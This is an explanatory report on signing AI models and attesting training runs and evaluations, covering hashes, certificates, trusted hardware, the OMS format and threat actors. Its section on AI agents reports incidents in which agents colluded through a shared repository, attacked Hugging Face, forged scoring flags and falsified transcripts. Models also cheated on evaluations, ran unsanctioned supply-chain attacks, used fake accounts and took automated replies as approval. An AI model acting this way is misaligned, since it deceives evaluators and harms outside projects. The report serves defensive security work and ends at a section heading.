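# Protecting the systems that sign AI models and attest to training runs and evaluations

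## What signatures and attestations certify about an AI model

Software companies sign the programs they distribute, so that a customer's computer can check who issued a program and whether anyone has changed it since. AI developers have begun to do the same with models. NVIDIA has signed every model of its own that it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its online model library, since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). (The coalition, CoSAI for short, is an industry group, and an NVIDIA employee was one of the paper's editors, so this is the company's own account.)

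A developer can also sign a statement about a model, for example that it came from a particular training run or reached a particular score in a safety test. Customers, regulators and other teams in the same company may then act on the statement without seeing the run or the test. How much they should trust the statement depends on what the signature covers and on who or what signed it.

### One model from training to release

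Suppose a developer trains a language model, tests it for dangerous capabilities and then publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. At each step, someone computes a hash of the files involved and signs a record that contains it. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that changes if the files change. At release, the record is a manifest, which lists all the model's files with their hashes and is signed as one unit.

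| Step | Who signs, and what | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The training service signs the hashes of the dataset, the training code, the settings and the finished weights | The evaluation team, which needs to know which model it has received |
| Evaluation | The evaluation team or an outside tester signs the hash of the weights, the version of the tests and the scores | Whoever decides on release, and later customers and regulators |
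| Release | The release team signs a manifest of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process) and the configuration files | The model hub, and everyone who downloads the model |

The hash of the weights appears in all three records and links them. If an insider swaps the weights after the tests, the hash in the release manifest won't match the one in the evaluation record. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a single signature at publication would also cover any changes made to the files in between.

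*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs in which each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. A verifier can therefore follow the chain from a deployed model back to the data and detect steps that are missing or out of order. The verifier first checks the signatures and the hashes of the artefacts, then the evidence about the machine and software that did the work, and then the chain itself, as far back as its policy requires. In preliminary tests, this added less than 8 per cent overhead to training. The tests used fine-tuning runs on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on a model that re-orders search results, so the figure may not carry over to a run across thousands of accelerators.

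### Hashes, keys and certificates

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash for any file, from a one-page licence to several hundred gigabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone with a trustworthy copy of a file's hash can detect a change of a single bit in the file. Getting a trustworthy copy is harder, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually also replace the hash printed next to it.

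Signatures deal with this. The signer generates a key pair, which consists of a secret signing key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, such as a manifest, the signer computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)),

where H is the hash function. The verifier recomputes H(*m*) from the message it received and runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*). With sound algorithms this succeeds only if someone used *sk* to produce *s* and *m* is still the same. An attacker who controls the download page can put up a different manifest, but without *sk* the attacker cannot produce a signature on it that passes.

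The verifier still needs to know whose key *pk* is. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) checks an applicant's identity and then signs a certificate, a document that binds the applicant's name to a public key. The verifier must check the CA's signature too, and this chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, usually the public key of a "root" CA, already installed on the verifier's machine. The root CA signs the certificates of other CAs, which sign the certificates of developers.

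*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the practical purpose of this layering. If a thief takes one developer's key, the CA can withdraw one certificate and issue another, and the trust anchor stays in place. A developer that uses no CA has to get its public key to verifiers through another channel they trust, and replacing the key later is difficult.

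### The parts of a code-signing service

In an ordinary software company, programmers send their work to a signing service rather than holding the signing key themselves. Cooper and colleagues describe such a service in enough detail to trace a request through it.

A developer submits a finished program to the signing service, which verifies the developer's identity and permission to request signatures for that project. One or more approvers then review the program under the company's policy and submit their approval with it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that companies consider requiring two approvers. The service checks that the program, approvals and accompanying data meet every requirement before signing with the key. The key is preferably kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that computes signatures without letting the key leave it. Each use of the key is recorded in an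 audit log.

Many services then send the signature to a timestamp authority, which runs separately from the signing service, keeps its clock synchronised to an authoritative source, and adds the time and its own signature. Certificates often expire long before people stop using the software. A timestamp lets a verifier accept an old signature because the key was valid on the day of signing, even if the certificate has since expired or someone has stolen the key.

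Verification happens on the customer's side, often inside the operating system. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It follows the certificates up to a trust anchor and confirms that they were in date and that their terms allow code signing. It also checks the timestamp and whether the CA has revoked any of the certificates, which tells verifiers to stop accepting them.

Nearly all of this carries over to models with little change, but approval is harder. Before signing a program, an approver can have a colleague read the source code. Reading a model's billions of weights reveals very little, so a person who approves a model for release relies mostly on records from training and evaluation. Those records are also signed claims, and they vary considerably in how much an outsider can check.

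### Integrity, provenance and property claims

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim in which a named identity vouches for something about a model.

An integrity claim has the form "A attests that model X has this hash". When a developer signs the manifest of a released model, a hospital that downloads the files can recompute every hash and compare it with the manifest. If the hospital has the right public key, it doesn't need to trust anyone else's report of the result. Signing protects only customers who run this check, so the coalition slightly overstates the benefit when it writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model.

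A provenance claim has the form "A attests that process P, run on inputs I, produced model X". For example, a training service might sign a statement that it produced a model's weights by fine-tuning a particular base model on a particular dataset, with the hash of each. A customer cannot determine this from the weights alone. Almost no one can afford to repeat a large training run as a check, and the repeat may not produce identical weights.

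A property claim has the form "A attests that model X has property P". An evaluation team might sign a statement that the model refused 97 per cent of the requests in a test set about biological weapons. Rerunning the test requires both the weights and the test set, so outsiders can't do it if customers reach the model only over the internet or if the evaluators keep the test set secret.

Makers of ordinary software already issue integrity and provenance claims. The coalition added property claims because models are harder to understand from their components than ordinary software is, and users need a record of how a model behaves. It recommends an extensible signature format that can carry such claims alongside the hashes.

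For any claim, the customer first decides whether to trust identity A on the subject, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the content. If the claim proves false, the customer trusts A less in future. This system is reasonable for suppliers with a reputation to lose, but it is less reassuring when the claim concerns a dangerous capability and the customer learns of the error after release.

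### Signed statements and hardware attestations

All three kinds of claim can rest on the word of a person or an organisation. Developers already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Laminator* that readers have to trust the developer who wrote the card. A dishonest developer could name a dataset it did not use, describe training settings it did not follow, or report an accuracy it did not measure. Signing the card establishes who is responsible for it but does not prevent any of these false claims.

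One remedy is to have someone other than the developer make the claims about a model. Duddu and colleagues describe a Hugging Face tool that lets a developer send a model to a trusted certifier, which computes some metrics and signs the result. This only works for metrics the certifier knows how to compute on material the developer is willing to hand over, so it doesn't help with confidential datasets or claims about how the model was trained.

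Another remedy is to have a chip produce the evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The operating system, and the cloud company that controls it, should not be able to read or alter the code and data inside. When a program starts in a TEE, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program and its initial settings. It then signs a hardware attestation, a report that contains the measurement. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker or cloud provider.

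*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists what the recipient of an attestation report has to check. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificates. The measurement must match one that the recipient already trusts. The report must also contain a fresh random value that the recipient supplied, so that no one can replay an old report from when the machine was running the right software.

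The word "attestation" is ambiguous. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 Internet Engineering Task Force standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, cites two official definitions. One concerns a signature over measurements stored in hardware, and the other concerns a statement by someone who has decided that a product meets certain requirements. Both are in everyday use, and the coalition's paper uses "attestation" mostly for signed claims by a named author. A buyer who hears that a developer has "attested" its safety tests should ask which meaning the developer intends.

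Signed statements and hardware attestations differ in who could deceive the verifier. The author of a signed statement could do so, as could anyone who gets hold of the author's key, while a hardware attestation is open to deception mainly by the chip maker or anyone who defeats the chip's protections. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the manufacturer in this role an "endorser" because it vouches that its devices measure software correctly and guard their keys. The verifier stores the manufacturer's key as a trust anchor. Attestation still requires some trust in people, because a measurement is only a hash and somebody has to establish what the program with that hash does.

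A mathematical proof that a computation ran correctly would remove the need to trust the chip. Duddu and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge proof of training, which keeps the data hidden, for logistic regression. One pass over about 262,000 records took 72 seconds, including the proof, but logistic regression is far simpler than a neural network. They and Bicakci turn to trusted execution environments (TEEs) because such proofs still require too much computation for large models.

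Developers can record either form of evidence in a transparency log, an append-only record of signatures or signed statements that parties other than the author can inspect. Those parties can also detect whether anyone later removes or rewrites an entry. The log cannot stop an author from lying, as the 2026 standard states, but it keeps a record of the false statement that others can check.

### A valid signature on a misleading score

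A signature on a model's weights would not show whether the scores published with the model came from those weights. Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with downloadable weights, in April 2025 is an example. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that LMArena said days later that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version below several older models, according to TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

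In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks".

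Meta did not sign the claim that Llama 4 Maverick scores 1417 on LMArena. If it had, with a well-protected key and a valid certificate, the signature would have passed every check. A customer would have known that the claim came from Meta, but would still have been misled about their own copy of the model.

A statement that included the hash of the tested weights would have been more useful, because anyone could have compared it with the hash of the published weights and seen that they differed. However, a signature cannot guarantee that the signer entered the hash of the model actually tested. A test program running inside a TEE could compute the hash from the weights it loads, so the developer would not enter it. The developer would still choose which version to test and which scores to publish.

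## Who might attack or misuse the signing system, and how this differs from code signing

Several parties could gain from a false claim with a valid signature, including a developer who wants to publish a flattering evaluation score. The table lists five of them.

| Adversary | Access at the start | False claim it wants certified | Protection it must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Code in a software package that the developer installs | "This altered model is the developer's release" | Checks on dependencies, and the barrier between the developer's jobs and the signer |
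| Insider | A staff account that can request or approve signatures | "These weights passed the tests" | A second person's approval, and the hashes that link one record to the next |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | The machines, and the software that runs beneath the developer's own | "This job ran inside a genuine TEE" | The chip's memory protection and its attestation key |
| Developer | Everything except the inside of the TEE and other people's keys | "Our model has this property" | Evidence that comes from a chip or an outside certifier |
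| AI agent | The tools, network and credentials of its own training or evaluation job | "This model passed the test" | The barrier between the job and the scorer, the logs and the signer |

### An outside attacker who enters through a dependency

Developers write only a small part of the code that trains a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that models also depend on framework libraries, hardware drivers and system software, any of which could let an attacker in. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) list training with a vulnerable framework version among the supply-chain risks of open models. They write that attackers have already exploited some of these risks.

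If an attacker gets malicious code into one of these packages, as happened with TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, the code runs with the permissions of whatever job installs it. If that job can request signatures, the attacker doesn't need to steal the signing key. The code can alter the weights before the job submits them, and the developer's own service will sign the altered version.

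Attackers can get malicious code signed without stealing the signing key. Intruders at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, added their code while the company was building its product, and the company then signed and shipped the result. The Coalition for Secure AI cites this attack when it warns that attackers can use a leaked key to sign malicious files, but the attack is better evidence that they can do without one. Short-lived certificates, which the coalition calls an emerging standard, limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack.

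The coalition also argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several systems, for example the one that produces the artefact and the one that signs it. This is true only if a job on the first system can't get a signature from the second just by requesting one.

Some attackers can ignore the signature because developers commonly sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through files that developers often change after signing, such as the templates that wrap a user's input before it reaches the model. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

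### An insider

Members of the release team handle the weights and request signatures as part of their job, so a dishonest request from one of them looks much like any other. Someone might make such a request without intending sabotage, because a failed safety test a week before a launch puts pressure on everyone involved.

The coalition warns that a "malicious or compromised insider" could tamper with a model between training and publication. A compromised insider may be an honest employee whose account an outsider has taken over, so controls against insiders are worth having even in a company that trusts all its staff.

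Linked hashes expose swapped weights, but they don't expose a wrong score entered by an evaluator who ran the right model, because every hash in that record is correct. A second approver would catch the wrong score only by checking more than the first person's summary, for example by reading a sample of the raw outputs or rerunning part of the test.

Administrators of the signing service are harder to constrain. They may be able to change the rules about who can approve a request and to edit the audit log afterwards. The log constrains them only if someone outside their control keeps a copy.

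### A cloud or data-centre operator

Most developers rent at least some of their machines. The company that owns these machines runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The company's technicians can also open the case.

A working TEE should keep the hypervisor out, but physical access is a more serious problem. A technician with enough time alone with a server can attach equipment to it, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from TEE hardware by physical means. An operator with such a key could sign a report about a TEE that does not exist.

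Extracting a machine's attestation key would be worth some effort to its operator. A developer may refuse to send its confidential weights to a rented machine until it receives an attestation that the machine will keep them isolated. A forged attestation would persuade the developer to send them. An operator could also cheat users of a hosted model by running a cheaper one in its place. Duddu and colleagues propose attaching an attestation to each answer, with hashes of the model, the input and the output, so that a customer can tell which model produced it. However, an operator who has extracted the attestation key could forge these attestations too.

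### A developer that makes false claims about its own model

Ordinary code signing assumes an honest publisher. The service that Cooper and colleagues describe protects a company's key from outsiders and individual employees, and shows customers which company issued the program. It does not prevent the company itself from signing something false.

*Laminator*, Duddu and colleagues' system, makes the opposite assumption. The "prover" trains, evaluates or deploys the model and wants to make a claim about it. The "verifier", perhaps a regulator or a customer, may not trust the prover. Besides the false model cards described earlier, Duddu and colleagues consider a prover that returns an answer the declared model did not produce.

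They treat everything on the prover's computing platform except the TEE as hostile, including the operating system and hypervisor, which the prover controls. The verifier trusts the chip manufacturer's key and the keys of outside certifiers, who vouch for facts that no program can compute, such as where a dataset came from.

To certify an accuracy figure, a program inside the TEE loads the model *M* and the test data *D*, measures the accuracy *A*, and produces

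Sign(*k*, (H(*M*), H(*D*), *A*)),

where *k* is a signing key that the prover cannot read. The prover can't change *A* afterwards or attach it to another model without invalidating the signature. It could still choose an easy test set, so the verifier also wants a certifier's signature on H(*D*).

The prover might instead write a program that always reports 99 per cent accuracy. The TEE would correctly attest that this program ran and produced that output. Laminator's verifier therefore keeps a list of approved programs, identified by their measurements, and of the claims each may make. A program approved to report a dataset's composition cannot certify a model's accuracy. Somebody has to draw up this list, which in the prototype is written into the verifier's code.

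All of this depends on the TEE resisting attacks by its owner. A developer that runs its own data centre has the same physical access as a cloud operator, and usually a stronger motive to forge a result about its own model. Regulators who plan to rely on hardware attestations should therefore ask where the hardware is and who has physical access to it.

### An AI agent acting outside its permissions

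An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often with network access. Since the summer of 2026 there has been good evidence that agents, unlike ordinary programs, sometimes try to influence the tests that determine whether their publisher will sign them.

The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI. They studied a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models.

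OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in software. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents shared a repository of software packages and found that they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

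Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without completing it. Many avoided using these flags because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check and the flags would have worked. A service that automatically signed each score could therefore have certified false successes even if nobody had compromised its key.

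The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, the records of what each agent did. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, always on a small scale, making the record show a different command from the one that ran. An approver who sensibly read the transcript before approving a score could therefore have been reading false evidence.

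METR acknowledges several limits to its investigation. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

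Other evaluators have seen similar behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. AISI points out that a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks, so an honest evaluator could unknowingly sign a false result.

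AISI then had its own incident. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions during a cyber test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

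AISI later built a simulation to measure how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the test, in which a model must solve difficult cybersecurity challenges and is able to attack open-source software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

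These figures come from tests AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. But the model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

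GPT-6 Astra posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, so people who approve signatures need to know that the colleagues they hear from are real. It also often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A signing service shouldn't let an agent get approval from another automated system in this way.

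A newer test measured AI agents' skill at attacking a network rather than their willingness to do so. In the test, which AISI published in December 2026, agents were told to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated administrator workstation and no deliberate weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra won control of the research domain in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

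AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. But developers often run their signing services on networks with similar defences. An agent with an administrator's credentials, or a human attacker who can afford $168, could not copy a key out of an HSM but might be able to request signatures in the administrator's name.

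### How certifying a model differs from signing code

Customers can sometimes check an ordinary program by rebuilding it. If the developer publishes the source code and the build gives identical results each time, anyone can compile the program and compare hashes. Customers can seldom repeat a large training run, and even small changes after training make a model harder to check. Many users run a quantized model, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization changes the files, so the signature on the original weights no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Quantization takes much less compute than training, so a customer could in principle repeat it if the publisher has recorded the exact tool and settings.

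AI developers are also likely to need more signatures. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* notes that fine-tuning, which changes only some of a model's parameters, requires repeated measurement and signing, and that some developers distribute small add-ons instead of new weights. Evaluation could add far more signatures. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, so signing a record of each run would have required that many signatures for one benchmark. No human approver can properly review each one.

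Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that even when publishers sign their models, customers have to arrange the check themselves when they download a model for use. The closest to an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. It verifies the signature before the software that uses the model starts, but only for jobs that someone has labelled for checking.

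| | Code signing | AI certification | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and opacity of the artefact | Reviewers can read the source code | Large collections of files, and reading the weights reveals little | Sourced for models: Coalition for Secure AI |
| Rebuilding as a check | Possible for some programs | Impractical for large training runs, perhaps feasible for quantization | Analysis |
| Kind of claim | Who published the program, whether anyone has changed it, and sometimes how the publisher built it | The same, and also how the model behaves | Sourced: Coalition for Secure AI |
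| Honesty of the signer | Customers assume it | Verifiers may doubt it | Sourced for AI: Duddu and colleagues; analysis for code |
| Signing volume | Usually a few signatures per release | Also fine-tuned versions, add-ons and evaluation records | Sourced for fine-tuning: *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*; otherwise analysis |
| Platform enforcement | Operating systems often check signatures | Customers mostly arrange their own checks | Sourced: Cooper and colleagues for code, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* for AI |
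| Reach of revocation | An operating system can refuse the program at its next check | Downloaded copies keep running, and derived models have different hashes | Analysis |

Some of these contrasts are matters of degree. Large software companies also sign many test builds, and many commercial programs also come without source code. Revocation also fails for ordinary software on machines that never check for it. The difference in whether the signer is assumed to be honest is more fundamental, because it changes whom the system has to protect against.

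Mistakes may also take longer to discover. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that failures in AI systems are often subtle and that the same input does not always produce the same output. A customer with a tampered model might attribute a bad answer to chance.

### The case for treating this as ordinary software security

A security engineer could reasonably object that most of these problems are familiar. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point about AI-powered attacks in general when AISI published the Zero Energy results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the necessary tools and standards already exist, but the urgency of using them is new. He recommended measures such as removing unnecessary internet access, protecting administrators' accounts, fixing vulnerabilities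 within hours and monitoring continuously for intruders, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

The incidents of 2026 give this view considerable support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could find one another because OpenAI let supposedly isolated jobs share a package repository. Anthropic reports that its Claude models were involved in four incidents because one evaluation partner's environments were mistakenly connected to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents in AISI's incident had live internet access and no explicit instructions about how they could use it. AISI identifies this as a possible cause. Better isolation and clearer permissions would have helped in all three cases, and by October AISI had changed the security of its own evaluations.

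The objection is largely right about outside attackers and insiders. A company that hasn't separated its training jobs from its signer, or that lets one person approve a release, should fix that before spending money on attested evaluations. The same controls also limit what an AI agent can reach, though AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

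The objection is weaker when the concern is whether a signed claim is true. Access controls can establish that the evaluation team requested a signature, but not that the model earned its score. They also don't protect a customer from a dishonest developer, because the developer runs the controls. The customer needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, which ordinary code signing was not designed to supply.

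## Choosing what to sign and when

Outside evidence about a model is useful only if the customer can tell which model it concerns. A hash links the evidence to the model, so the developer has to decide which files to hash, when to sign, and what each signed record should identify.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a list of a model's files and hashes with one signature over the whole list. The signing tool builds it up in layers:

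1. It hashes each file in the model's folder, with SHA-256 or another supported function.
2. It lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. Such a statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) summarises it. In OMS the subjects are the files and their hashes, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the reference tool. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate has room for further details.
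4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE).
5. It adds whatever a verifier will need to check the signature, such as the public key or the chain of certificates. If a transparency log holds the signature, the tool includes proof of the entry. The finished package is a "Sigstore bundle", after the open-source signing project Sigstore.

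The bundle is a small file that sits beside the model. The coalition prefers this to putting the signature inside the model files, which would mean changing every model format.

A verifier checks the signature first, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM language model. Deleting the model's configuration file makes the check fail, even though the weights are unchanged.

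The signature protects only the files in the manifest. The reference tool skips files that belong to the version-control system Git, which is harmless if nothing loads them. Leaving out prompt templates is riskier because it allows the attack that *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes. A developer should list every file that the serving software will read, and the verifier should reject any extra file that the software would load.

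### Why one signature covers all the files

A developer could sign each file separately, but valid signatures would not show that the files belong together. Someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every check would pass. Red Hat warns about this kind of mixing. Separate signatures also can't show that a file is missing. The coalition points out that customers would have to fetch and check many signatures for one model.

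The opposite approach is to hash the whole model as one block of data. This keeps the files together, but a customer who needs only some of them must process them all, and correcting one line of a configuration file means hashing the entire model again.

A signed manifest avoids both problems. Several machines can hash different files at once, and a customer can check one file against its entry. Checking a single file is useful when a hub offers the same model in several file formats and the customer downloads only one.

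Suppose a model consists of 160 files of 10 GB each, or 1.6 terabytes in total, and each worker can hash 2 GB per second.

| Task | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the model with one worker | 160 × 10 GB ÷ 2 GB/s | 800 seconds |
| Hash it with 16 workers | 10 files each × 5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Store the hashes | 160 × 32 bytes | 5,120 bytes, plus the file names |
| Check one file | 10 GB ÷ 2 GB/s | 5 seconds |

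If someone changes one byte in the 73rd file, that file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest, though the other 159 will. The verifier rejects the model and can identify the changed file, but not what changed inside it. Putting the new hash in the manifest would invalidate the signature. If the change was a legitimate correction, the developer can rehash that file in 5 seconds and sign the new manifest.

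The 50-second figure assumes that storage can supply 32 GB per second to the 16 workers. Disks are often much slower. Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* measured how much time hashing adds on a rented machine with an ordinary cloud disk. Downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent, but reading it back for a separate hashing pass added 53 per cent. Where possible, a signing or checking tool should hash files while it is already writing or reading them.

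*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the graphics processor that will run the model. The paper reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and that its method hashes models up to 269 times faster than its baseline. This makes it practical to check a model each time it loads. However, the design also copies the signing key into the graphics processor's memory. A developer could avoid this by keeping the faster hashing and sending only the hashes to a separate signer.

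### Signing at the end of training and at publication

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training job request a signature itself, using a short-lived certificate tied to that job. The software that saves the weights could make the request automatically. NVIDIA instead signs just before publication. The coalition recommends signing at both points.

Suppose training ends on 1 March and the developer publishes the model on 1 April. In the meantime, an insider with access to the storage changes some weights. If the developer signs only at publication, the signature covers the altered weights and customers cannot detect the change. If the training job signed a hash of the original weights on 1 March, the release service can compare that hash with the hash of the files it is about to publish and stop the release if the two differ.

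Someone still has to compare the hashes. Two valid signatures on different hashes don't help if the release service accepts any files the release team submits.

A signature from training is also not enough on its own. Training jobs save many intermediate versions, and a developer may abandon a finished model because it failed a safety test. The training signature shows that the job produced the files, but only a publication signature shows that the developer decided to release them. The publication record should include the model's name and version. Kliukovkin points out that otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older or different model signed by the same developer.

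Neither signature reveals tampering during the training run, so Google (2025) recommends signing during training on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

### Converted, quantized and fine-tuned models

The hashes from March and April may differ without any tampering. Release teams convert weights to another file format or split them into files of a different size, which changes the file hashes even if every weight stays the same. A release service that requires identical hashes will block these releases, but ignoring differences will let tampered weights through.

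Whoever changes a model should sign a linking statement that records the hashes of the old and new models and the process that turned one into the other. The coalition asks for a new signature on every derived model, including retrained, fine-tuned, distilled and quantized versions. Signing only the new files, without identifying the old ones, would show who published them but not where they came from.

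How much the statement has to record depends on the change. For a format conversion, the converter's version and settings may be enough. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai converted one developer's original weights with the named converter and reproduced the published file exactly, though they tested only one model this way.

Quantization needs a longer record. A quantization program groups weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that minimizes rounding error in each block. Different processors and compilers can round intermediate results differently, which sometimes leads the search to a different scale. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program. With the default settings, the two machines produced different outputs in three of the four formats.

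A compiler setting that prevents the processor from merging a multiplication and an addition into one step removed the differences in that test. It had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model checked. As of September 2026, the setting was not the default in llama.cpp.

Liu and Tsai also audited the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used for quantization, and only 19 gave the version of llama.cpp. An outsider therefore lacked the information needed to repeat the quantization and attribute any difference to tampering.

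Many of these files may still be reproducible. In four well-documented repositories, the published information was enough to recreate one of eight quantized files. Liu and Tsai could recreate seven of the eight on the Linux machine once they supplied the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model.

They also tried to recompute a calibration file, which records how important each weight is and guides the rounding. They used the same model and text as the publisher, but none of the file's 186 sets of values matched exactly. Quantizing with their version changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model. A linking statement for quantization should therefore include the hash of the calibration file that was used, and the publisher should release that file.

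For fine-tuning, the statement should name the base model, the training data, the code and the settings, but verifiers mostly have to trust whoever signed it. Hashing each layer separately can help them check one part of the claim. If a developer says it left certain layers unchanged, as happens in some kinds of fine-tuning, the hashes of those layers should match the base model's. Gan and Ghodsi include such hashes in their signed records for this purpose.

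A correct linking statement doesn't make the new model safe. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Even an honest person following the recorded process exactly would produce the harmful file, and anyone repeating the process would get the same result. Safety tests on the original are weak evidence about the quantized version, so the developer should also test the version that customers will run.

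### What an evaluation statement must name

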